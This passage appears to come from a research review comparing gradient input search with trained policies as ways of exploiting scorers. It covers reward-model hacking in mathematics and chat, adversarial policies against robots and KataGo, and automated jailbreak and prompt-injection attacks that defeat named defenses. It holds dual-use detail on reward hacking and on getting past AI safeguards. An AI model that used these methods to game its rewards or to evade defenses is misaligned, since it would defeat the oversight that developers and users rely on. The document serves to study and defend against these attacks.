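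## Input search and training run against the same reward

Tiwari and colleagues ran both input search and policy training against the same reward models, which score each step of a mathematical solution from 0 to 1. At each step, Skywork's models estimate the chance that the solution will succeed, so the reward is the score of the last step. Qwen's model is designed to find the first mistake, so the reward is the lowest step score.

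The input search used gradients over blends of tokens to look for one string that would raise the average reward of eight flawed solutions when added to each of them. The solutions were to problems from AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics competition. The string was then tested on eight flawed solutions from AIME 2025.

| Reward model | AIME 2024, nothing added | 50 tokens | 100 tokens | AIME 2025, nothing added | 100 tokens |
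|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 0.237 | 0.576 | 0.954 | 0.305 | 0.924 |
| Skywork 7B | 0.287 | 0.352 | 0.346 | 0.320 | 0.377 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.658 | 0.354 | 0.437 | 0.287 | 0.245 |

The search raised the reward a lot on the smaller Skywork model and slightly on the larger one, but lowered it on Qwen's model. The samples are small, and Qwen's model scored the unaltered solutions at 0.658 on one set of eight and 0.287 on the other.

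In the training runs, a small language model wrote its own solutions to the 2024 problems and learned only from the reward. When Skywork 1.5B scored the solutions, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never passed 4%. When Qwen's model scored them, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The language model had learned to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

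On Skywork 1.5B, input search was the stronger attack. Its string raised the reward for flawed solutions to the 2025 problems to 0.924, while the trained policy averaged 0.641 on problems from the same year. The two exploits were fairly similar. The strings were mostly formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore," and "Thus,", and the policy wrote elaborate solutions with bad reasoning.

Tiwari and colleagues tested how much the policy's exploit depended on wording. When they reworded its solutions to the 2025 problems without changing the mathematics, the average reward fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained policy averaged 0.246, so wording accounted for 43% of the gain from training. They attribute the rest to content, but given the policy's accuracy, little of it can come from correct mathematics. Rewording ordinary solutions lowered the larger Skywork model's scores by only 0.02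 on average, so the policy's exploit was unusually sensitive to rewording, though more than half of the gain remained.

### What each search was allowed to change

The gradient-based input search had to keep the flawed solution, while the policy could replace the whole response. Training's success on Qwen's model is therefore not clear evidence that it found an exploit the search had missed.

This matters a lot when the reward is the lowest step score. If step j contains a mistake, then

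$$R = \min_i r_i \le r_j$$

and r_j depends only on the text up to step j. Nothing added after the mistake can help. Tiwari and colleagues therefore put the tokens before the solution, where the search had to find a preamble that would make the reward model overlook errors still to come. The policy avoided the problem by writing no steps that could be wrong. An input search over whole responses would have had the same sentence available, and might well have found it.

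Tiwari and colleagues suggest that the search failed because raising one step's score pushed others down. That may be part of the reason, but the search may also have been weak, since it ended below its starting point. The search was much easier with Skywork's models because the tokens went after the solution and only the last score counted. So the difference between the two families may reflect the scoring rule and the position of the tokens more than the robustness of the networks.

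*AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) gives an idea of how much this freedom helps. The researchers targeted language-model judges that answer yes or no to whether a response is correct. They had each judge generate likely continuations of a question, up to seven tokens long, and kept the ones that made the judge accept a response containing no answer. They used these strings in two ways.

When a string replaced the whole response, at least one string from the collection fooled Llama 3.2 3B on an average of 91% of the questions it had already judged correctly. When Li and colleagues added the strings after a wrong solution instead, the figure fell to 27.5%. It fell from 86% to 58% for Omni-Judge, a specialized mathematics judge, and from between 79% and 100% to at most 23% for the Qwen and Gemma judges. Li and colleagues used fewer strings in some of the tests that kept the wrong solution,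 which may explain part of the drop. Even so, keeping the solution seems to make the attack much harder.

They also trained a very small policy against one of these judges, Qwen3-30B, without showing the policy any of the strings. In five of ten runs on one set of mathematics problems, the judge wrongly accepted at least 200 of the policy's 8,000 responses. Across these runs and ten more on easier problems, 88% of the wrongly accepted responses were empty. As in the run against Qwen's process reward model, the policy had learned to avoid saying anything that could be wrong. The first ten runs differed only in their random seed, and half of them avoided this collapse, so a single training run is weak evidence about what training usually does.

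Li and colleagues argue that a policy might naturally write strings like theirs, because the strings have a perplexity of 1 to 100, compared with 10⁶ to 10⁸ for strings found with gradients. A string of n tokens with probability p has a perplexity of

$$p^{-1/n}$$

so a five-token string with a perplexity of 10 has a probability of one in 100,000, and a training run could easily come across it. At a perplexity of 100, the probability is one in ten billion, which is already too rare for most runs. At 10⁷ it is one in 10³⁵. Their argument is convincing for the lower part of their range.

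### Removing the preference for sensible text

The gibberish experiment of Zhang and colleagues, which scrambled the policy's tokens with a fixed random substitution, came at the question from the other side. If Φ is the substitution and π₀ is the starting policy, the probability that the reward model initially reads a text z is

$$P_0(z) = \pi_0\big(\Phi^{-1}(z)\big)$$

The substitution is one-to-one, so the reward model can still receive any text. But for it to receive a sensible English answer, the policy would have to write the particular nonsense that turns into that answer, which is extremely improbable. The substitution therefore removed the usual preference for sensible text, and no KL penalty limited how far the policy moved.

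They also tried a second version, in which the policy and the reward model had different vocabularies and the reward model interpreted the policy's token IDs using its own vocabulary. Both versions worked on both reward models.

| Text | Average score, Llama-based reward model | Average score, Qwen-based reward model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | +17.48 | +8.12 |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | −7.94 |
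| Trained policy, random substitution | +43.78 | +14.81 |
| Trained policy, mismatched vocabularies | +33.64 | +16.86 |

On the Llama-based model, the scrambled responses scored worse than random tokens before training, so the substitution didn't give the policy an exploit. But it probably preserved some of the policy's tendencies, including repetition, because fluent text repeats common words and phrases and the scrambled version repeats their substitutes. The winning responses consisted largely of repeated fragments, so a tendency to repeat may have helped this search, as square-shaped perturbations helped Square Attack.

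The exploits could also be very long. In the version with mismatched vocabularies, full 2,048-token responses scored above +30 on the Llama-based model, but responses cut to 1,792 tokens scored only about +7. The reward model scored only complete responses during training, so the policy wasn't rewarded for making the earlier part score well by itself. An input search over 20 or 100 tokens couldn't have found this exploit.

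Zhang and colleagues compared their results with GPT-5 answers and random tokens, but not with a gradient search. A gradient search might have found nonsense that scores far above +43.78, or it might have stopped well below that, so we can't tell from this experiment which method searches better. They also didn't report results from the same training without the substitution, which would have shown how much the preference for sensible text protects an ordinary policy.

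### Rewarding a policy for bad answers

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, left the policy's language alone and changed what it was rewarded for. Their method, Adv-RM, trains an attacker to write responses that a target reward model likes and a second reward model dislikes. With R₁ as the target's score and R₂ as the second model's, the attacker's reward is

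$$R_{\text{adv}} = \begin{cases} R_1 - \lambda R_2 & \text{if } R_1 > T \\ R_1 - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

T is the average score of ordinary responses to the same prompt, and C is large enough that missing the threshold T is always worse than passing it. The attacker started as Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary chat model.

They compared it with two other attacks. One was a policy trained on the target's score alone, for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. The other was TextFooler, an input search that swaps words for synonyms. An attack succeeded if the target scored a response higher than an alternative that people judged better.

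| Target reward model | Adv-RM | Ordinary training, continued too long | Synonym search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma 27B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 24% | 13% |
| Nemotron 340B | 79% | 18% | 18% |

People judged only about 50 responses per method, but the differences are large. The synonym search was at a disadvantage because it tried to preserve the meaning of a decent response, and rewording a decent response usually leaves it decent.

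The comparison with ordinary training is more informative because both policies learned by reinforcement from scores. That kind of search could find the exploits, yet the ordinary policy mostly didn't use them. In a related experiment, Bukharin and colleagues found that the ordinary policy often wrote good responses with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. Good responses also score well, and the ordinary reward doesn't favor a bad response over a good one with the same score. FAR.AI's paper rated the incentive to exploit a reward model as high and the ability as only medium, but in these experiments the policy had the ability and only a fairly weak incentive to write bad answers.

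Most of the exploits were readable. Skywork's model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, and Nemotron 340B gave them to responses without punctuation. But against Llama-Nemotron 70B, the attacker learned to put nonsense in the middle of a long text. This is good evidence that a policy that starts out writing fluently can learn to produce at least some gibberish if it is rewarded for text that another scorer rates poorly.

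Bukharin and colleagues tried λ values between 8 and 12, so the second model's score counted much more than the target's once a response had passed the threshold. This favors exploits that work on one reward model but not another. They acknowledge that the method can miss responses that exploit both, which would include much of what people call length or style bias.

They then added about 1,000 of the attacker's responses to the reward model's training data as examples of bad answers. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Ordinary policies trained on the repaired reward model also kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps. This favors Greenblatt's side of the argument about correcting exploits as they appear, because the repair took only two rounds and no new human labels. But it tripled the computation, from 224 to 672 GPU-hours, and only delayed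 reward hacking.

### Loosening the prior one notch at a time

The substitution in the gibberish experiment removed most of the prior at once. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves*, used a search in which the strength of the prior is adjustable. Their method, REFORM, writes a response one token at a time and uses the reward model to choose among the k likeliest next tokens. To find bad answers with high scores, it picks

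$$y_i = \arg\max_{v \,\in\, \text{top-}k} \Big[ r(x, [y_{<i}, v]) + \alpha \log \pi(v \mid x, y_{<i}) \Big]$$

where x is the prompt and π is a language model trained on human preferences with the labels reversed, so that it tends to write harmful answers. The second term favors fluent text, and α sets how much that matters. The method needs no gradient, but it has to score unfinished responses, which reward models don't learn to judge. With k at 5, a 500-token response takes 2,500 scores.

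When Pathmanathan and Huang raised k to 10 or more, the search found more bad answers that outscored good ones, but the answers became less readable. They kept k at 5 to avoid filling the reward model's new training data with meaningless text. Five choices per token still allow about 10³⁴⁹ different responses of about 500 tokens, but the search can use only plausible tokens, so it misses some exploits that need implausible ones.

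They also argue that ordinary training should be safer than their search, because alignment methods keep the policy close to the starting model. If that model doesn't write strange artifacts, they think the reward model won't guide the policy toward them. Their policies did remain readable, but they used early stopping, so this only tests fairly gentle training. The attacker that inserted nonsense into its answers suggests that harder training can push a policy further toward such artifacts.

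### Searching over instructions

An optimizer can also leave the weights alone and change what the policy is told to do. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, compared this with ordinary training on three tasks whose rewards had known flaws:

- Multiple-choice questions, half of which contained a hint toward a wrong answer. On those, the reward was for following the hint.
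- Conversations with simulated users who held delusional beliefs. The reward was for agreeing with users who trusted AI and for giving sensible answers to the others.
- Word puzzles in which the model had to criticize its own solution. An AI grader read the criticism too, so it paid to leave the criticism out.

In the instruction search, a strong model such as GPT-5.2 read a batch of responses with their rewards, then rewrote the instructions for a smaller model, Qwen3-30B. If the new instructions got a higher reward on the same batch, the search added them to a pool of candidates for further rewriting. Each search could score up to 1,000 responses.

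Training Qwen3-30B's weights took 20 to 160 times as many responses as searching for instructions, and usually reached a higher reward. On two of the three tasks, no set of instructions matched the trained policy's reward. Biddulph and Carroll suggest that many small updates explore better than a few large rewrites. When they showed the rewriting model some responses from the trained policy, the reward on the word puzzles rose by 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. So the trained policy had learned a way to raise the reward that the instruction search had missed, and at least part of it could be put into words.

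The instructions usually stated the exploit openly. On the word puzzles, among models that exploited the reward often, the instructions described the exploit in 93% of the cases where it occurred, while the trained policy's written reasoning described it in 1%. In most of the searches, the researchers had told the rewriting model to look for exploits. Only one search without that prompting found this exploit reliably, and its instructions described the exploit in 32% of cases.

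These training runs also used no KL penalty, and the policies still learned ordinary exploits, such as flattery and silence about mistakes. Removing the penalty is therefore not enough to make a fluent policy drift into gibberish. The test isn't very demanding, though, because each task had a readable exploit that earned a high reward, so the policy had little to gain from anything stranger.

### Where the two kinds of exploit overlap

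If input search and training exploit the same weaknesses, a scorer trained to resist one should also do better against the other. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, trained reward models to resist several kinds of altered text, including token swaps chosen with the gradient and irrelevant inserted sentences. Policies trained on these reward models hacked the reward less and were better aligned. However, the extra training can also make reward models more accurate on ordinary text, which would help policies even if search and training found unrelated exploits.

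Li and colleagues did something similar, training the Qwen3-30B judge to reject the strings from their search. The average number of wrongly accepted responses per run then fell from 655 to 42, and none of ten runs collapsed. Across both sets of problems, the number of wrongly accepted empty responses fell from 11,594 to 74. The judge's new training data also included realistic wrong answers. Zhao and colleagues had found that training on ordinary judgments removes most of a similar problem, so the strings may account for only part of the improvement.

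| Search | Access to the scorer | Prior | Typical exploit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiwari and colleagues, token search | Gradient | None on the added tokens; the flawed solution stays | Strings of connecting words | 0.237 to 0.954 (Skywork 1.5B); 0.658 to 0.437 (Qwen) |
| Same, training | Scores | Fluent starting model | Elaborate wrong solutions; one empty sentence | Above 0.8 (Skywork 1.5B); 1.0 (Qwen) |
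| Li and colleagues, string search | Scores | Likely continuations | Short openers | Over 90% of questions in 22 of 24 tests, replacing the response |
| Same, training | Yes or no | Fluent starting model | Empty responses | 5 of 10 runs collapsed |
| Zhang and colleagues, training | Scores | Scrambled by the substitution | Repetitive gibberish | +43.78, against +17.48 for GPT-5 |
| Bukharin and colleagues, training | Scores from two reward models | Fluent starting model | Repeated prompts, missing punctuation, some nonsense | 79% to 100% success |
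| Pathmanathan and Huang, guided writing | Scores of unfinished text | The five likeliest tokens | Harmful answers with high scores | More exploits, less readable, at k of 10 or more |
| Biddulph and Carroll, instruction search | Scores | Instructions in plain English | Openly stated strategies | Less reward than training on two of three tasks |

The strangest exploits in the table come from a policy trained on scores alone, and the gradient search on Skywork 1.5B found mostly ordinary words. So whether an exploit looks like an adversarial example seems to depend more on the prior, and on what else the reward favors, than on whether the optimizer changes inputs or weights. The scorers and budgets differed, so this comparison could easily be misleading. A much better test would use one reward model and let both methods write the whole response, up to the same length. It would run the training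 with and without the token substitution, and the gradient search with and without a penalty for improbable text.

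## Policies trained to beat a fixed opponent in games

Most policies that fooled reward models started as fluent language models, which limited what they tried. Game-playing policies can start from random weights, and researchers have trained some solely to beat one opponent. The score is then the result of the game, and an exploit is a way of winning that would fail against a competent player.

### Winning by falling over

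In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked simulated humanoid robots. Other researchers had trained these robots for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps by self-play, in which policies learn by playing against current or past versions of each other. Gleave and colleagues froze one policy, the victim, and trained an adversary against it for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the number used to train the victim. The adversary never saw the victim's weights. Its only reward came at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw.

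A frozen victim is just part of the environment. If T gives the next state of the game from the current state s and both players' actions, the adversary faces

$$T_\alpha(s, a_\alpha) = T(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu), \qquad a_\nu \sim \pi_\nu(\cdot \mid s)$$

where π_ν is the victim's policy. Only the adversary's action a_α is left to choose, so this is an ordinary one-player reinforcement learning problem, as training against a frozen reward model is.

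In one game, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The normal blocker won 47% of the time. The adversary, a blocker trained to beat this runner, won 86% of the time without ever standing up. It crumpled to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker from the runner by fixing the runner's reading of its opponent's position at a typical starting value. The blinded runner did worse against the normal blocker, whose win rate rose to 78%, but it beat the adversary 99% of the time. So the adversary's posture was an adversarial input, which it created by moving its body within the rules.

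Strange behavior alone rarely beat the runner, since opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of the time. But the adversary's postures did cause activity in the victim's network that was even less typical of normal games than the activity caused by random movement, so legal moves can be off-manifold.

The attack did worse at sumo, where a wrestler that falls loses at once. The adversary learned to kneel in the center of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against two others it won only 62% and 45% of the time, less than normal opponents did. The attack did much worse still with four-legged robots, whose joint positions gave it 15 numbers to manipulate instead of 24. Gleave and colleagues take this as evidence that attacks are easier in higher dimensions, but the evidence is fairly weak because a four-legged robot is also harder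 to knock over.

### Beating KataGo

The robots weren't very skilled, so their weaknesses might have reflected poor training. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) chose a much stronger victim, KataGo, the leading open-source Go program. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and the number of visits measures how much it searches before each move.

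Wang and colleagues' first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. This is close to a technicality, so they forbade KataGo from passing prematurely and trained again.

The second adversary was trained with 14% as much computation as KataGo and found a much more serious weakness. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is far stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. The adversary loses to human amateurs, so its wins don't come from general skill at Go.

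The weakness involves rings of stones. In Go, a connected group stays on the board as long as at least one point next to it is empty, and the opponent captures the group by filling the last such point (called a liberty). The researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes the attack:

1. The adversary builds a small group of stones.
2. KataGo surrounds it, and its own stones form a ring.
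3. The adversary surrounds the ring from outside.
4. KataGo passes up several chances to save the ring, and the adversary captures it.

KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

KataGo's creator, David Wu, suspects that the network learned a way of counting liberties that works on branching groups but fails on loops. For example, if the network passes a count from stone to stone, the count would come back around a ring, and the network might add the same liberties twice. In the discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, one participant doubted that this fully explained the failure, because KataGo solves simpler problems with liberties inside a group. Wu replied that this supported the theory, since KataGo fails consistently when there is a large ring and succeeds when there isn't.

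Other programs have the same flaw. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the adversary chose its moves by predicting KataGo's replies, and it is such a weak player that it should have won almost no games. People adapt the method better than the adversary does. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the game records and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. The researcher won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, enough for a human professional to beat almost anyone.

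A recent match shows how large that advantage is. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*). But Shin received a two-stone handicap in each game, worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move (羊城晚报, 2026, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*).

### How sparse the feedback was

An adversary that starts with random weights almost never beats a strong Go program, so wins and losses alone would have taught it almost nothing at first. Wang and colleagues therefore started it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as it improved. They also trained it to predict other features of each game, such as who ended up owning each point, so that it could learn from games it lost. When the adversary looked ahead, it could query KataGo's network to see how KataGo would probably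 reply.

The last of these matters a lot. A later adversary of the same kind won 81% of games against its victim when it could look ahead in this way, but 13% when it used only its trained network. These adversaries are therefore partly direct optimizers, because they run a new search in each position. They had no gradients from the victim, but they got far more information than one score per game.

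Input search has also been applied to games. Wang and colleagues describe a search that added two chosen stones to a board and made KataGo play badly, but only when KataGo used fewer than 50 visits of search. The altered positions were unrealistic because they implied that KataGo had just chosen a poor move. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, which searches for situations where a policy fails, without gradients or a trained adversary. That makes it fast, but an opponent may be unable to bring about the situations it finds. A trained adversary has to reach its winning position by legal play against a victim that is trying to win, so a real opponent could use any exploit it finds.

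### Attempts to repair KataGo

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, and in one test it lost all 50 games. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired KataGo, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits using a slightly different ring.

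Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses more thoroughly. The first was this same training on ring positions, in versions of KataGo that had received more than twice as much. The second was nine rounds of alternately training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. For the third, they trained a new Go program built on a vision transformer, because Wu had suggested the flaw might come from KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small patches.

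| Defense | Attack | Victim's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, to December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions, to December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, same new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
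| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack was the only new kind of exploit in the table. KataGo needlessly gave up two stones, and the rule against repeating a position then prevented it from recapturing. The attacker trained with 6% as much computation as its victim, and the new attacker in the nine-round experiment used less than 5%.

Defending against any one attacker was easy. After nine rounds, the victim beat all the earlier attackers in the series, usually losing only a few percent of games to them. But it failed against rings that differed in size, position or the shape of the group inside, differences that hardly matter to a person. This is consistent with Gleave's view on correcting exploits one at a time. The defenses did make attacks harder, though. After about 1,400 GPU-days of training, the new attacker stopped improving, with a 4% win rate at 4,096 visits,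 whereas the original adversary had quickly learned to beat the undefended KataGo at higher visit counts.

Attacking took 18 times as much computation as defending in the nine-round experiment, so the victim saw few distinct attacks. Tseng and colleagues think a much larger and more varied collection of attacks might work, and nine rounds are too few to rule that out.

The flaw may well persist. Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* lists circular groups among the problems that Go programs still struggle with. In 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a user-submitted account of a livestream, the champion Ke Jie claims that people can now beat the best programs by playing like a fool, even after giving them nine stones. The account includes no games, so it is weak evidence about any particular program.

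The same pattern has appeared outside games. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained an attacker against a neural network that corrects errors in quantum computers. Training the network on attacks cut the attacker's success rate from 91.2% to 16.2%. A new attacker trained from scratch then found a different weak point.

### Reading the opponent's internal state

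The adversaries so far knew how their victims behaved, but not what was happening inside them. Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, trained white-box adversarial policies, which also observe the victim's internal state at every step. They used a simulated football game in which each policy controls a team of 11, and compared attackers that saw different things:

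- only the game itself, as in earlier work
- the victim's probabilities for its next action, and its estimate of how well it was doing
- the activity in the last layer of the victim's network
- all of these

The victim's estimate should be useful because one side's gain is roughly the other's loss. If V is a player's expected future reward, then

$$V_{\text{adversary}}(s) \approx -V_{\text{victim}}(s)$$

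so the attacker gets a ready-made guess at its own prospects in every position, without having to wait for a goal. Over 20 victims, all three white-box attackers beat the ordinary one. The two that saw the network's activity did as well after 5 million steps as the ordinary attacker did after 50 million, and they ended up stronger.

This tenfold reduction came from extra information alone, since the attackers didn't compute gradients through the victim. The reward was also less sparse than in the robot games, because advancing the ball earned a small reward. White-box access helped less elsewhere. It made an attack on the language model GPT-2 faster but no better in the end, and it gave no clear improvement when Casper and colleagues used adversaries to make a simulated robot more robust.

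### Frozen opponents and frozen reward models

Ordinary self-play differs from these attacks because the opponent learns too. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) writes the two problems side by side. Leaving out a constraint on the adversary that appears in both, an attack on a fixed victim is

$$\min_{\alpha} \; U(\alpha, \nu)$$

where U is the victim's average result, α is the adversary's policy and ν is the victim's. Adversarial training adds a second optimizer, which adjusts ν to raise the same U. An exploit that works today then becomes tomorrow's training data for the victim.

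Idealized forms of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but KataGo remained exploitable after more than 15,000 GPU-days of training. Tseng and colleagues ruled out the convolutional network as the cause and now suspect self-play itself. When a program plays only opponents that share its blind spots, training does little to make it explore the positions where those blind spots matter.

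A reward model that stays fixed during training is like the frozen victim, since nothing in the run corrects its flaws. Retraining it on fresh human judgments makes it more like an opponent that learns in rounds. The Go results suggest that retraining will stop known exploits but may not stop close variants.

One reason to expect ordinary reward-model training to find fewer exploits than these adversaries did is that a language model can usually raise its score by improving its answers. This may be why the policies that Bukharin and colleagues trained on an ordinary reward mostly didn't exploit it. An adversary with a seventh of KataGo's training budget, by contrast, was unlikely to win by playing good Go, so nearly all the reward it could reach came from exploits.

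The second reason is the adversary's starting point. Wang and colleagues note that random initial weights encourage an adversary to look for weaknesses instead of becoming a stronger player. Tseng and colleagues likewise started the gift attacker from an early version of the adversary to encourage exploration. A language model in RLHF starts out good at its task, so the closest equivalent in Go would be an adversary that began as a copy of KataGo. That adversary might eventually have found the rings, or it might just have learned to play slightly better Go.

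## Trained attackers compared with gradient and sampling search on language models

A policy trained to attack a language model usually starts out fluent, as an ordinary RLHF policy does, but like the Go adversaries it earns reward only by making a target fail, for example by getting it to comply with a harmful request. The scorer is the target model together with whatever judges its response. Researchers have also run gradient search and random sampling against many of the same targets, so the methods can be compared fairly directly.

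### Success and variety

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, made an early comparison. Their target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, and a smaller classifier judged whether its replies were offensive. Gopher also wrote the questions, in four ways:

- Sampling 500,000 questions from a one-line prompt. About 3.7% of them drew an offensive reply.
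- Adding some of the successful questions to the prompt as examples. This raised the success rate without much loss of variety.
- Fine-tuning on the successful questions. This did about as well, with less variety.
- Reinforcement learning on the classifier's score, starting from the fine-tuned model. With the weakest KL penalty, over 40% of questions succeeded.

In that last run, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". With a stronger penalty, the questions were about as varied and effective as those written by paid human adversaries.

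A 40% success rate was possible without such a collapse. Sampling had already found 18,444 questions that worked, and a list that drew 40% of its questions from those would have had about the same success rate with much more variety, provided that those questions kept working. But variety didn't increase the reward, so training kept making one successful type of question more common. If ordinary reward-model training behaves like this, the exploits seen in one run may be a small sample of those available.

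*DiveR-CT* (2024) describes this loss of variety as also common in later work. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Beutel, Xiao and colleagues gave the attacker many separate goals and rewarded it for differing from its earlier attempts. Its attacks became considerably more varied and remained effective.

### Training a model on the results of search

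Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrompter*, trained Llama 2 7B to read a harmful request and write a suffix that gets another model to comply. Reinforcement learning with PPO, a standard algorithm, gave poor results, so they alternated between search and imitation:

1. For each request, build a suffix one token at a time. Sample 48 candidates for the next token from the attacker's own predictions, and score each by how likely it makes a compliant opening, with a penalty for unnatural text. Keep four promising partial suffixes.
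2. Fine-tune the attacker to write the suffixes that this search found.
3. Repeat, for ten passes through the requests.

The search uses the target's probabilities but not its gradient. It also improves during training, because a better attacker proposes better candidates.

The table gives success rates on the requests used in training. It includes two versions of GCG, the gradient-based token search. One runs a new search for each request, and the other finds a single suffix for all of them.

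| Target | GCG, new search per request | GCG, one suffix | AdvPrompter, one attempt | AdvPrompter, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 99.1% | 55.2% | 56.7% | 93.3% |
| Vicuna 13B | 95.4% | 49.6% | 48.7% | 81.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 56.6% | 69.6% | 97.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 23.7% | 0.3% | 8.0% | 17.6% |

These rates are somewhat too high because any response without a refusal phrase counted as a success. A stricter judge lowered them by 10–15% but didn't change the ranking of the methods.

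With a single attempt, AdvPrompter did much worse than a new search for each request, the same amortization gap seen earlier with image generators. Ten attempts closed most of the gap, and each takes only a second or two. AdvPrompter's success rate against Vicuna 7B dropped on new requests, to 33.4% with one attempt and 87.5% with ten.

Llama 2 was harder to attack, probably because early attempts rarely made progress. When Paulus and colleagues first trained the attacker on suffixes that worked against Vicuna 13B, its success rate with one attempt rose from 8.0% to 23.4%, about the same as GCG's. Better initial training can therefore replace a lot of search.

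The trained attacker's suffixes were also more natural, with average perplexities of 7 to 159, compared with over 80,000 for GCG. This difference comes from the penalty and the fluent starting model, so it isn't evidence that training by itself makes exploits more readable.

Training took about 16 hours on two GPUs, while GCG needed about 20 minutes per request and could attack about 50 requests in that time. GCG is therefore faster for a few requests, but training is much faster for thousands.

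### One loop, four kinds of attacker

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, describe nearly all attacks on language models as a loop in which the attacker proposes candidates, scores them, selects the best and updates whatever produces the next proposals. Gradient search updates the string itself, and reinforcement learning updates a policy's weights. The paper's evolutionary search updates a pool of past attempts, which a language model uses to write new ones, while human attackers revise their attempts by hand.

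"The Attacker Moves Second" tests 12 defenses, some against jailbreaks and others against prompt injection. It attacks each one with the automated method expected to work best.

| Defense | How it works | Automated attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPO | Optimized protective prompt | Gradient | 96% |
| RPO | Optimized protective prompt | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers, StruQ | Training on known attacks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
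| Data Sentinel | Hidden test task | Reinforcement learning | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Emphasis on the user's instructions | Evolutionary search | 95% or more |
| Meta-SecAlign | Training on known attacks | Evolutionary search | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate attack detector | Evolutionary search | 90% or more |
| PIGuard | Separate attack detector | Evolutionary search | 71% |
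| MELON | Second run with a hidden task | Evolutionary search | 76%, or 95% knowing the defense |

The results depend on the model behind the defense. With GPT-5 Mini, the evolutionary search succeeded 47% to 81% of the time, varying by defense.

RPO is the only defense tested against both gradient search and reinforcement learning, and the two results differ by two points, which is too little to matter. Nasr and colleagues still consider gradient attacks on text unreliable and recommend the other methods. Gradient attacks also take a lot of computation. GCG in its original form scores 512 candidates in each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all, while the evolutionary search used at most 800 queries.

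The search was also compared with people on 29 scenarios. It succeeded in 69% of them, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario. But this compares one run of the search with many people, often hundreds. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two.

The trained attacker sometimes exploited its own reward. Against StruQ, the reward measured how likely the target was to produce a certain phrase. The attacker learned to repeat text many times. Language models tend to echo repeated text, so this raised the score without showing a weakness in the defense. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

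### Search and training with a small budget

*Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) offers the best direct comparison. Its method, AutoInject, trains a small policy with 1.5 billion parameters to write a suffix of up to 30 tokens after a handwritten injection. The tests use AgentDojo, the simulated workplace described earlier, where an attack succeeds only if the agent takes exactly the action the attacker wanted.

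Early attempts almost always fail, so AutoInject doesn't rely on success alone. It asks another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to compare each new suffix with the best one so far. The reward is

$$R = 0.7\,s + 0.3\,u + \gamma q$$

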